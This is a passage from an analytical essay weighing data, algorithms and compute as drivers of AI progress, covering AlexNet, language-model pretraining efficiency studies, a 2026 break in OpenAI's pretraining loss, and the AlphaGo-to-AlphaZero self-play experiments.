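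Adding data beyond the contest's own images, however, helped much less. Training pictures from the wider ImageNet collection cut AlexNet's error only from 16.4% to 15.3%. Neural networks were also already succeeding where data existed. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton's group at Toronto trained one on GPUs to recognise speech, and the results surprised him. Without ImageNet, the revival of neural networks would probably have begun in speech, and progress in image recognition would have come later, once someone else used online workers as Li had.

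Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever trained AlexNet on two Nvidia gaming graphics processors (GPUs), hundreds of times faster than they could have on an ordinary processor. If the factor was 200, a one-week run would have taken nearly four years without the GPUs. They would have had to use a much smaller network or a large cluster of computers. But they depended on GPUs this much only because of the algorithms of the time. By 2019, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, researchers needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet. With 2019's methods, the four-year run would have taken about a month, so a patient team could have managed without GPUs. Better ideas would have replaced the missing chips, as in the model with partial substitution.

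All three inputs were therefore necessary, or nearly so, with the methods of 2012. Li similarly described the result as neural networks, big data and GPU computing converging for the first time. The missing inputs changed over time. In 1998 the convolutional network existed, but both the images and the chips were missing. By 2010 the images were public, and for more than three years Nvidia had offered CUDA, software that let researchers program its GPUs for work other than graphics. A large network that ran efficiently on those chips was still missing. AlexNet also used dropout, a new technique that switches off random parts of the network during training so that it memorises less.

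Mainstream computer-vision researchers had also "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 contest, as LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio later wrote. The contest helped to change their minds because everyone trained on the same images and faced the same test, so sceptics could not attribute the result to better data or an easier task. In 2013 the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. A forecaster in 1998 would have had to watch for labelled images and faster chips. By 2010 both were available, and a forecaster would have had to watch for a team willing to use them to train an unfashionable network.

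## Data and model improvements measured separately in pretraining

ImageNet's annual contest kept the training images fixed, so a better score had to come from a better method or faster chips. Language models have no comparable record because developers usually changed the training text, the architecture and the amount of compute all at once from one generation to the next. Researchers who want to know how much each change helped have to infer it from old results or train small models themselves.

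### The older estimate and what it counted as algorithms

The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared hundreds of language models in 2024. Gundlach and colleagues report that this study found the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which means efficiency grew 2.83-fold a year. The estimated total gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 22,000-fold, or roughly 14 halvings.

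Ho's team estimated how much of the improvement came from larger training runs, attributed the rest to the passage of time, and counted that remainder as algorithmic progress. But a model from 2022 differed from one from 2014 in the quality of its training text as well as in its architecture, and this method does not separate the two effects. The figure of 22,000 therefore includes gains from better data.

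The estimate may also be too high. Newer models tended to be larger, so a statistical fit can easily attribute gains from size to a model's date. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 critique by Whitfill, who argues that correcting for this kind of bias could shrink the estimate about tenfold.

### What changes to the model account for

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the total using ablations, experiments that change one component of a system and measure the effect. Starting from a small transformer, they varied the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the network's numbers), the method for marking word positions, and several other components, and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the changes reduced it by a factor of 7.9.

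Multiplying the separately measured gains gives 21.7, which is more than the combined gain, so the improvements overlap. For example, if two changes both make training steadier, a team that has adopted one gains less from the other.

The total rises to about 76 after adding published estimates for three improvements the experiments did not cover: mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network runs for each token; better data; and better ways of cutting text into tokens. The 22,000 figure is still about 290 times larger.

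They argue that most of the missing gain comes from two innovations whose compute-efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run. The first is the transformer. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When the researchers removed the other transformer improvements since 2017 together, they found that the efficiency gain from those improvements barely grew with scale.

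The second is a correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into bigger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla after the model they trained. With a hundred times the compute, a developer who follows it uses ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Kaplan's team went wrong partly because they experimented on small models, where the two rules give similar results. The correction is an idea about data and provides no new source of it, but developers who adopt it need far more text.

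The reconstruction below uses the compute budgets of 2023. Each share is a percentage of the logarithm of the gain, so that the shares add up to 100%.

| Change | Compute-efficiency gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| Switch to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

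The total is smaller than Ho's by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, tokenisation, minor innovations or errors in their own extrapolation could explain the difference.

The researchers extrapolated the 2023 figures from much smaller models, transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that the Chinchilla rule implies, training the largest would use about 10¹⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, single additions or multiplications). The 2023 figures are for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a hundred thousand times more. The two innovations still account for most of the gain when the researchers widen or narrow the measured difference in scaling by 25%, but the figure of 352 is much less certain. It also depends on how well they tuned the LSTM. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs, and the researchers acknowledge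 that better settings could narrow the gap. In a similar case, specialists long thought that one simple optimiser was inherently bad at training transformers, until a 2025 study found only a very small disadvantage with the right settings.

### Why a scale-dependent idea pays out gradually

To see how an idea can keep paying out for years after anyone last improved it, suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute, C. For the LSTM it is a × C^(−α), and for the transformer b × C^(−β), with β larger than α. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute that the LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C:

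compute-efficiency gain = k × C^(β/α − 1)

where k is a constant. Because β/α is more than 1, the gain rises with C. If the exponent β/α − 1 is 0.35 and compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the gain grows by a factor of 4.1^0.35, or 1.64, every year. That is close to the 63% a year that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for modern transformers compared with LSTMs. After ten years, the same idea is worth about 140 times as much as when it was new.

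The measured rate of progress depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers with no other design changes. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM improves by 63% a year, but relative to an ordinary transformer it stays at a factor of 2, so measured progress is zero.

Over shorter periods the effect is smaller. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next. Its old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. If it instead tests the new algorithms with the old budget, the gain might be 2.5-fold. The difference between the two figures comes from the bigger budget.

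This makes the idea view hard to judge from a chart of progress. The most valuable idea in the record may not have produced a visible jump when someone found it, because compute grew steadily and the benefit grew with it. If a developer holds back on large training runs and then scales up quickly, it can gain years of that benefit at once. Small experiments are also a poor way to predict these gains. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, a method could even hurt performance at small scales and help at large ones, in which case nobody would discover it without an expensive run.

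### Crossing yearly recipes with yearly corpora

Gundlach and colleagues ran no data experiments, partly because loss is a poor measure of progress when the training text changes. A model trained on news will predict news well whatever its general ability. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided this problem by scoring models on how well they answered questions. Their experiment is similar to the swap that Beren Millidge had proposed, but it uses a data set and a training method from each year instead of from only two years.

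For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took one published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and settings) and one public corpus. The recipes range from the one for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to the one for OLMo 2, an open model. The earliest corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest is Ultra-FineWeb, whose makers used a learned filter to select text from far larger web scrapes. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipe and corpus with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

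At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of data improvements had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and six years of model improvements the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. That is 3.6 doublings from data and 1.9 from models, so data supplied about two-thirds of the progress. Patel and Han describe the data gain as 3.24 times larger, but that is the ratio of the multipliers, not of the doublings.

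The experiment starts in 2019, after the transformer was introduced. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a 20- to 50-fold improvement at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, the scale Patel and Han used. That is more than the gain from all six years of data improvements. A study that began in 2016 would probably have concluded that pretraining progress came mostly from models.

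The experiment also doesn't measure what happens when developers gain access to a new data source. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens, and even the 2019 corpus has more text than that. If Patel and Han used a ratio close to this, a shortage of text could not have limited these small models, so the data gain came from choosing better pages rather than having more of them.

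### How scores can add when compute savings do not multiply

Patel and Han conclude that data and model gains are mostly independent, because an additive formula with one term for the recipe and another for the corpus explains 88% of the variance in scores. If the compute savings were independent too, they would multiply, and six years of progress would save a factor of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. But their joint rate of 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15× over six years.

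An additive formula can fit well even when the gains overlap heavily. Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. A 12-fold compute saving is then worth 10.8 points and a 3.7-fold saving is worth 5.7, which add up to 16.5, but a joint 15-fold saving is worth only 11.8.

| | 2019 data | 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 0 | 10.8 |
| 2025 recipe | 5.7 | 11.8 |

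The new recipe adds 5.7 points on the old data but only 1 point on the new. Despite this strong interaction, the best additive formula still explains 94% of the variance in these four scores, because most of the variance comes from the difference between old and new data. Explaining 88% of the variance is therefore weak evidence of independence.

The scores could also add exactly even though the compute savings don't multiply. Suppose data always adds 10.8 points and the recipe always adds 5.7, for a total of 16.5. The amount of compute equivalent to those points depends on the curve relating score to compute. On a multiple-choice test, a weak model scores near the guessing level, and extra compute barely helps until the curve steepens. The first 10.8 points might then require 12 times as much compute and the next 5.7 only 1.25 times as much, which again gives 15. A less interesting possibility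 is that a yearly rate fitted to all the models differs from a comparison of the first year with the last.

If the gains truly overlap, a developer with good data gets less from further work on model recipes. If only the curve bends, work on data and work on recipes remain equally useful, and the compute figures are misleading. Scores for individual combinations at several levels of compute would help show which explanation is right.

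### Whether the result holds at larger scales

Patel and Han themselves doubt that the 12-fold data gain carries over to frontier models. A small network has little capacity, so training on useless pages leaves less of it for good ones. A large network can train on a lot of poor text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and repeating that text dozens of times may produce a worse model than using more text of lower average quality. Frontier developers are especially likely to face this problem because they train on up to 100 times more text per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends, to get smaller models that are cheaper to run.

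Some evidence at larger scales comes from a comparison of data sets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues cite. In it, the DCLM team reported a tenfold efficiency gain from its new corpus, DCLM-Baseline, though most older web corpora were within a factor of three of one another. A good filter can apparently still save a lot of compute at a thousand times Patel and Han's scale. The modest differences among the older corpora suggest that the gains came from a few good filters rather than steady yearly progress.

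The choice of test probably favours data too. OLMES consists of benchmarks, and the makers of recent corpora select pages that raise benchmark scores, whereas architecture changes are not targeted at benchmarks in this way. Patel and Han also did not study synthetic data. They consider it crucial because curation cannot keep improving a fixed stock of web pages forever.

### Millidge's case for data and Byrnes's fivefold breakdown

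Millidge, who makes the strongest general argument for data, would not regard the benchmark problem as a flaw, because he defines high-quality data as data that matches the tasks people care about and measure. He expects that Llama 2 would beat the newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. He also argues that a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data would have been much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark, even if someone had extended that data to the right length. No company released such a model, so observers credited the improvement to scale.

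Millidge also cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data. Each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories, as far as he could tell. Companies that pay so much for examples written by experts presumably find them useful. But spending does not show how large the gain is, and Millidge says he is relying on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. His argument also covers paid expertise, while Patel and Han's experiment used only public text.

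Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts much of this argument but thinks "algorithmic progress" covers too many different things to have a single rate. He divides it into five kinds.

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better learning algorithms | transformer, Chinchilla rule, mixture of experts | the transformer, then perhaps 10 times since 2018 |
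| Longer context | attention designs that need less memory | important, but hard to quantify |
| Engineering for particular hardware | faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | large at first, then limited |
| Data | expert examples, distillation, filtering | important, size unknown |
| New abilities | human-feedback training, RLVR, images | not a saving in compute |

The third row helps to explain some very high estimates. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, but Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, and usage drops to 40% because they are harder to coordinate. It then rewrites its software to get back to 60%. An engineer may count the rewrite as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, though to an outsider the company has only bought more compute. Such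 gains are also limited, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's theoretical speed.

Byrnes checks his breakdown against nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat seven years later cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes splits this reduction into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for data. GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat is trained on carefully selected educational text.

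Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, chose the factors to multiply to exactly 600, so the check shows only that his account is consistent with the total. Still, his guesses of 8 for data and 5 for algorithms, published seven months before Patel and Han's results, are not far from their measurements of 12.0 and 3.7. By his figures, data supplied about 45% of the improvement excluding hardware, compared with two-thirds in Patel and Han's experiment.

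The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a set loss as fast as possible. The training data is fixed, as it was for ImageNet. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4.4% each. Two of the most active contributors said in interviews that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

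So methods can improve a great deal without any change in data. The figure of 33 is much larger than Patel and Han's 3.7 partly because it measures wall-clock time, which includes gains from engineering for one kind of chip. Byrnes notes that one entrant cut the record time by 9% just by installing a newer version of the underlying software. Entrants also tune everything to a single tiny model, and some of those gains would probably disappear in a larger one. But progress in 82 small steps doesn't fit the idea view if that view means that progress waits for one key insight.

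### The 2026 break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

All the experiments so far used small models and found gradual gains. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, covers much larger ones. It reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's 13 base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI only make use of the intelligence that comes from predicting text, and that loss is therefore the best single measure of how fast the field is moving.

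Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss series and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The annual improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%.

Steady growth in compute cannot explain why the curve became seven times steeper. Under an ordinary scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so the curve should slowly flatten if compute and efficiency grow at constant rates. For it to steepen this much, the combined growth rate of compute and efficiency must have risen at least sevenfold.

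However, the earlier line is an unusual baseline. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, despite being almost three years apart. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. OpenAI's products improved over those years mainly through reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3. The factor of seven therefore compares a period of rapid improvement with a long period when loss barely fell, rather than with the normal speed of pretraining.

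The break looks much less dramatic if we spread the whole fall evenly over the period. On the fitted lines, the fall was about 0.07 in the three and a quarter years before February 2026 and about 0.12 in the nine months after it. That is 0.19 in four years, or a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier slope.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw thinks this is roughly what happened at OpenAI, which had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, its president, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated ideas together and use chips it had been unable to exploit. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough for another very large run, which usually takes three or four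 months. gw argues that outsiders should treat delayed research and compute as the "null hypothesis to beat", and criticises Cotra and Denain for leaving it out.

This explanation fits both the stall and the burst. If it is right, the decline in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and chips. It explains when the improvements arrived but not much about what they were, because two years of accumulated research could consist of better filters, better architectures or both. If gw is right, the jump was delayed because OpenAI couldn't complete a larger training run, and fixing that presumably took a mixture of engineering and ideas.

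A new algorithm is a second possibility. It is more plausible because an algorithm's value can depend on scale, so an idea that helped little in small experiments could have become very valuable once OpenAI scaled up. But nobody outside the company has identified such an idea, and a single insight would explain why loss kept falling through several models after Spud only if larger runs kept increasing its value.

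An explanation based on better data would have to account for how sudden the break was. In Patel and Han's experiment, public corpora improved efficiency by an average of about 1.5 times a year, far too slowly for a break like this one. OpenAI could have found a much better way to make synthetic text or trained its models on more code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some pretraining gains to come from routine decisions such as how much code to include. Since OpenAI's test consists of code, more code in training would reduce the measured loss faster than it improved the model in general.

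The fourth candidate, AI-assisted research, could have sped up work on both data and algorithms. Patel and Han relay Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements to corpora are the kind automated researchers could find by filtering the text differently, training a model, and checking whether it does better. The timing roughly fits, since METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up from October 2025 and attributed much of it to automation.

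There are reasons to doubt this. The 2024 break in capability scores shows that a laboratory can double its pace without help from coding agents, which, as nostalgebraist points out, were not yet good enough for anyone to credit them. Lorica (2026) also reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. This suggests that the burst has not happened yet, though he may expect a second and larger one.

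On the public evidence, gw's account best explains the date of the break, because only it predicts the flat stretch beforehand. AI assistance may well have made the later part of the fall steeper. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year through 2027, a two-year backlog will explain the fall poorly, and either automation or a new algorithm will explain it better.

### Doubts about what the loss curves measure

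Part of the break could come from how loss is measured. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how a company splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's total penalty on a file is 900. If the file has 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90. If another tokenizer splits it into 1,200 tokens and the total penalty stays the same, the loss is 0.75, even though the model predicts the file no better.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and generally produces fewer tokens, which would raise the loss per token and hide some real progress in 2024. That would make the early line too flat and the break too sharp, but it would not produce the steep fall in 2026. OpenAI also admits that its sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord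 worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but does not rule it out.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. Its loss also falls over time, so pretraining has kept improving at a second company. The two curves are not on the same scale because each company tests on its own code. Davidmanheim (2026) adds in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word, which makes its loss look lower. Kaplan finds loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but neither curve shows how much of the improvement came from data and how much from the model.

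To separate efficiency from spending, outsiders would need to know how much compute each model used. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. Even with that chart, the size of the gain would depend on the lowest loss any model could reach, which is above zero because some of what a programmer writes next is unpredictable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists this unknown floor among four weaknesses of the measure.

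The amount of compute that an improvement in loss is equivalent to depends heavily on the assumed floor. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.904 for GPT-4o and about 0.76 for the point at which models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Suppose that the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.093, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues measured on small transformers. The improvement is then equivalent to about 19 times more compute if the floor is 0.3, and about 1,000 times more if it is 0.6. A company could reach a factor of 19 with a larger run and a few years of ordinary progress, but a factor of 1,000 would be much harder to explain without something new.

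Broader measures of ability also show no break to match the fall in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a research note that METR published on 5 December, says that OpenAI's loss departs from its earlier trend while two capability indexes, including Epoch AI's, do not. METR tentatively explains the gap by suggesting that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. Loss does not measure that skill, and reinforcement learning can change it greatly. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

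## AlphaGo to AlphaZero and data made by self-play

Outsiders cannot tell how much of the 2026 fall in OpenAI's loss came from data and how much from method, but the Go programs that DeepMind built between 2015 and 2017 are much better documented. DeepMind described each main version in detail and ran experiments that changed the data and the network separately. Data and method are still hard to separate, because from 2017 the programs learned only from games they had played against themselves, so the algorithm produced the data.

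In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search every continuation. Chess programs get around this limit by evaluating positions with formulas that experts wrote and tuned by hand. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, explains that nobody managed to write good enough rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn them.

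### From human games to a closed loop

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained the first AlphaGo in stages. A network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions played on KGS, an online Go server. It then improved by playing earlier versions of itself. Finally, a second network learned to estimate who was winning.

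There was too little data for that last stage. Successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result, so the second network memorised the human games. Its error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers therefore had the first network play 30 million games against itself and trained the second on one position from each. Its error was then 0.226 on games it had seen and 0.234 on new ones.

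AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced these stages with a single loop. It starts from a network with random parameters.

1. The network receives a position and outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win).
2. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search explores what might follow. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play to a position it has not yet examined and asks the network to evaluate it.
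3. The search counts how often it tried each move. These counts, turned into probabilities, are π, and the program uses them to choose its move. It plays both sides this way until the game ends.
4. The rules determine the winner, which gives the result z.
5. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v closer to z. The new network guides the next round of games.

At each step of a simulation, the search picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far after that move, and U is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had little attention:

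U = constant × p(move) × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

The network's loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the legal moves a. The first term penalises a wrong estimate of the winner and the second a wrong guess about what the search would prefer. The third discourages large values of the network's parameters, θ, which helps to prevent memorisation. Suppose there are three moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search visits them 400, 1,000 and 200 times. Then π is 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125, and the second term is 1.13. It would be 0.90 if the network had matched the search exactly. If the network also put v at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term adds 0.64.

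The loop works because the search plays better than the network that guides it. The finished AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the move the network rated highest. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Training the network on the search's stronger moves improves the network, which in turn makes the next search stronger.

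Silver, Hubert and colleagues then generalised the method as AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). They removed the tricks that depended on Go's symmetry, allowed for draws, and used almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), training a separate network for each game.

### What each version used

The table includes matches with AlphaGo Master, an unpublished version of AlphaGo that beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, and with Stockfish, a champion chess program. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

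| | AlphaGo, 2015–16 | AlphaGo Zero, short run | AlphaGo Zero, long run | AlphaZero at Go | AlphaZero at chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human positions | 30 million | none | none | none | none |
| Self-play games | 30 million (2015 version) | 4.9 million | 29 million | 21 million | 44 million |
| Training time | several months (2016 version) | 3 days | 40 days | 34 hours | 9 hours |
| Chips in matches | 176 GPUs, later 48 TPUs | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs |
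| Result | 5–0 against Fan Hui, 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 100–0 against the 2016 AlphaGo | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | 60–40 against the short-run AlphaGo Zero | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |

The row for self-play games fits the data view poorly, because AlphaGo had already trained on self-play in 2015, with more games than the short run of AlphaGo Zero used. AlphaGo Zero's games were better data because a new procedure produced them, using far more computing. AlphaGo's network chose each move in its training games with a single evaluation, while AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move. At 150 moves a game, AlphaGo's 30 million games took about 4.5 billion network evaluations, and AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million took about 1.2 trillion, or 260 times as many.

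AlphaZero also used most of its chips to generate data, with 5,000 first-generation TPUs playing games and 64 newer ones training the network on those games. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but in that time the 5,000 chips did 20,000 chip-hours of self-play, which would have taken a single chip more than two years.

### What the ablations isolate

The first of AlphaGo Zero's two ablations compared training on human games with training on self-play. The researchers trained a network of the same design to predict moves from the KGS games. It correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, against 49.0% for the self-play network, but the self-play network beat it at Go within the first 24 hours of training. The self-play network also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207. These figures come from the paper's table,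 although a sentence in the paper gives the comparison the other way round.

This experiment holds the network design fixed and shows that human games were unnecessary and that imitating them led to a weaker player. It doesn't show whether the data or the algorithm caused the difference, because both changed. One network copied a fixed set of games, while the other, trained with far more computing, learned from a search that kept improving.

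AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison to AlphaGo Zero. It used the same learning algorithm and type of network, but its training began with human games and it kept some hand-designed features.

| Version | Elo rating | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 | |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 |
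| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 |

AlphaGo's rating rose by 1,446 points between the version that played Lee Sedol and AlphaGo Zero. About 77% of that rise came while the program still began its training with human games, and removing those games added at most the remaining 327 points. This split is approximate because DeepMind did not match the versions for size or length of training, but learning without human games, the best-known part of the result, accounts for the smaller part of the gain.

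The second ablation compared network designs. The 2016 AlphaGo used two ordinary convolutional networks, one to choose moves and one to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single residual network for both. In a residual network, each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. The researchers trained all four combinations of separate or combined networks with ordinary or residual layers, using the same 2 million self-play games and the same loss function. Residual layers added over 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks added about 600 more.

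The data is fixed here, so by the swap test the gain of roughly 1,200 points is algorithmic. A player with that advantage would win about 999 games in 1,000 on average. The gain is about as large as the whole step from the Lee Sedol version to AlphaGo Master. Part of it reflects speed, because every player had five seconds a move and one network takes less computation to run than two.

Neither ablation tests the loop itself, in which search is part of training. The best evidence on that comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* by Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), who independently developed the same idea at University College London and called it Expert Iteration. They worked on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Starting from one trained network, they continued training with either Expert Iteration or REINFORCE,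 the older method that AlphaGo had used in its second stage. Across five runs of each, Expert Iteration produced stronger networks faster, measured by the number of network evaluations, and improved more steadily.

They also found that a search guided by their network beat an unguided one in 97% of games, while an unguided search with twice as many simulations beat the original unguided search in only 56%. These win rates correspond to advantages of about 600 and 42 Elo points. Even if every further doubling had helped as much as the first, which is unlikely, the unguided search would have needed about 14 doublings, or some 20,000 times as many simulations, to match the guided one.

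DeepMind (2017) likewise attributed most of AlphaGo Zero's gain in power and efficiency to the change of algorithm. The company was judging its own invention, but the experiments mostly support its conclusion.

### Whether method or computing power came last

All the parts except one existed before 2017.

| Input | When it became available |
|---|---|
| The rules of Go | ancient |
| A strong program trained by self-play | 1992, TD-Gammon |
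| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 |
| Residual networks | 2015 |
| TPUs in Google's data centres | 2015 |
| Training a network on its own improving search | 2017 |

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM, learned by playing against itself and adjusting its estimate of who would win as each game went on. Silver and colleagues describe its eventual level as superhuman. Researchers soon tried the same approach in other games. Two Go programs that learned by self-play, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level. In chess, Meep started with random weights, trained by self-play and won 13 of 15 games against international masters, but it relied on human-designed features and could not compete with the best conventional programs.

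So self-play data had been available for 25 years but had produced little in Go. Part of the missing method also existed by 2014, when Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues trained a network to imitate tree search on Atari games. Their network played well below the level of the search, and they never used it to improve the search, so the two did not keep improving each other.

Computing power is harder to rule out. AlphaGo Zero used roughly 100,000 times more computation in training than Anthony and colleagues did. With their smaller amount of computation, they used the same idea to train a 9 × 9 Hex program that beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, in 75% of games at equal numbers of simulations. A newer MoHex was about 250 points stronger than MoHex 1.0 on a larger board, so they claimed only that their program was competitive with the best. For full-sized Go, AlphaZero trained for 34 hours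 on 5,000 chips, or 170,000 chip-hours. The same run would have taken about 19 years on one chip, and more than two years for a university group with eight chips.

In 2016 DeepMind had the opposite combination, with plenty of computing power but no search inside the training loop. The resulting program beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, but later lost 100–0 to AlphaGo Zero. Search-guided training came last, but residual networks and TPUs preceded it by only about two years, so the order is weak evidence about which of them the jump depended on. In the network ablation, the residual design also accounted for a large share of the gain in strength. The safest reading is that the lack of a method delayed this jump, and that without the new chips the method would have remained limited to small boards.

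The double discovery supports one claim made by defenders of the data view, that somebody will soon supply any particular idea. If both groups had failed, a third would probably have found the loop before long. But no new data source prompted either group. The idea became worth trying because networks could now imitate a search accurately.

### Was Go progress a jump?

Silver and colleagues wrote that a computer victory over a professional had seemed "at least a decade away". They cite three works for this, but two date from 2000 and 2002, so that decade had already passed when AlphaGo played Fan Hui. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in playing strength and predicted superhuman Go in about four years, which was one year too early. Progress then slowed, and anyone who repeated the extrapolation in 2014 would probably have predicted a later date.

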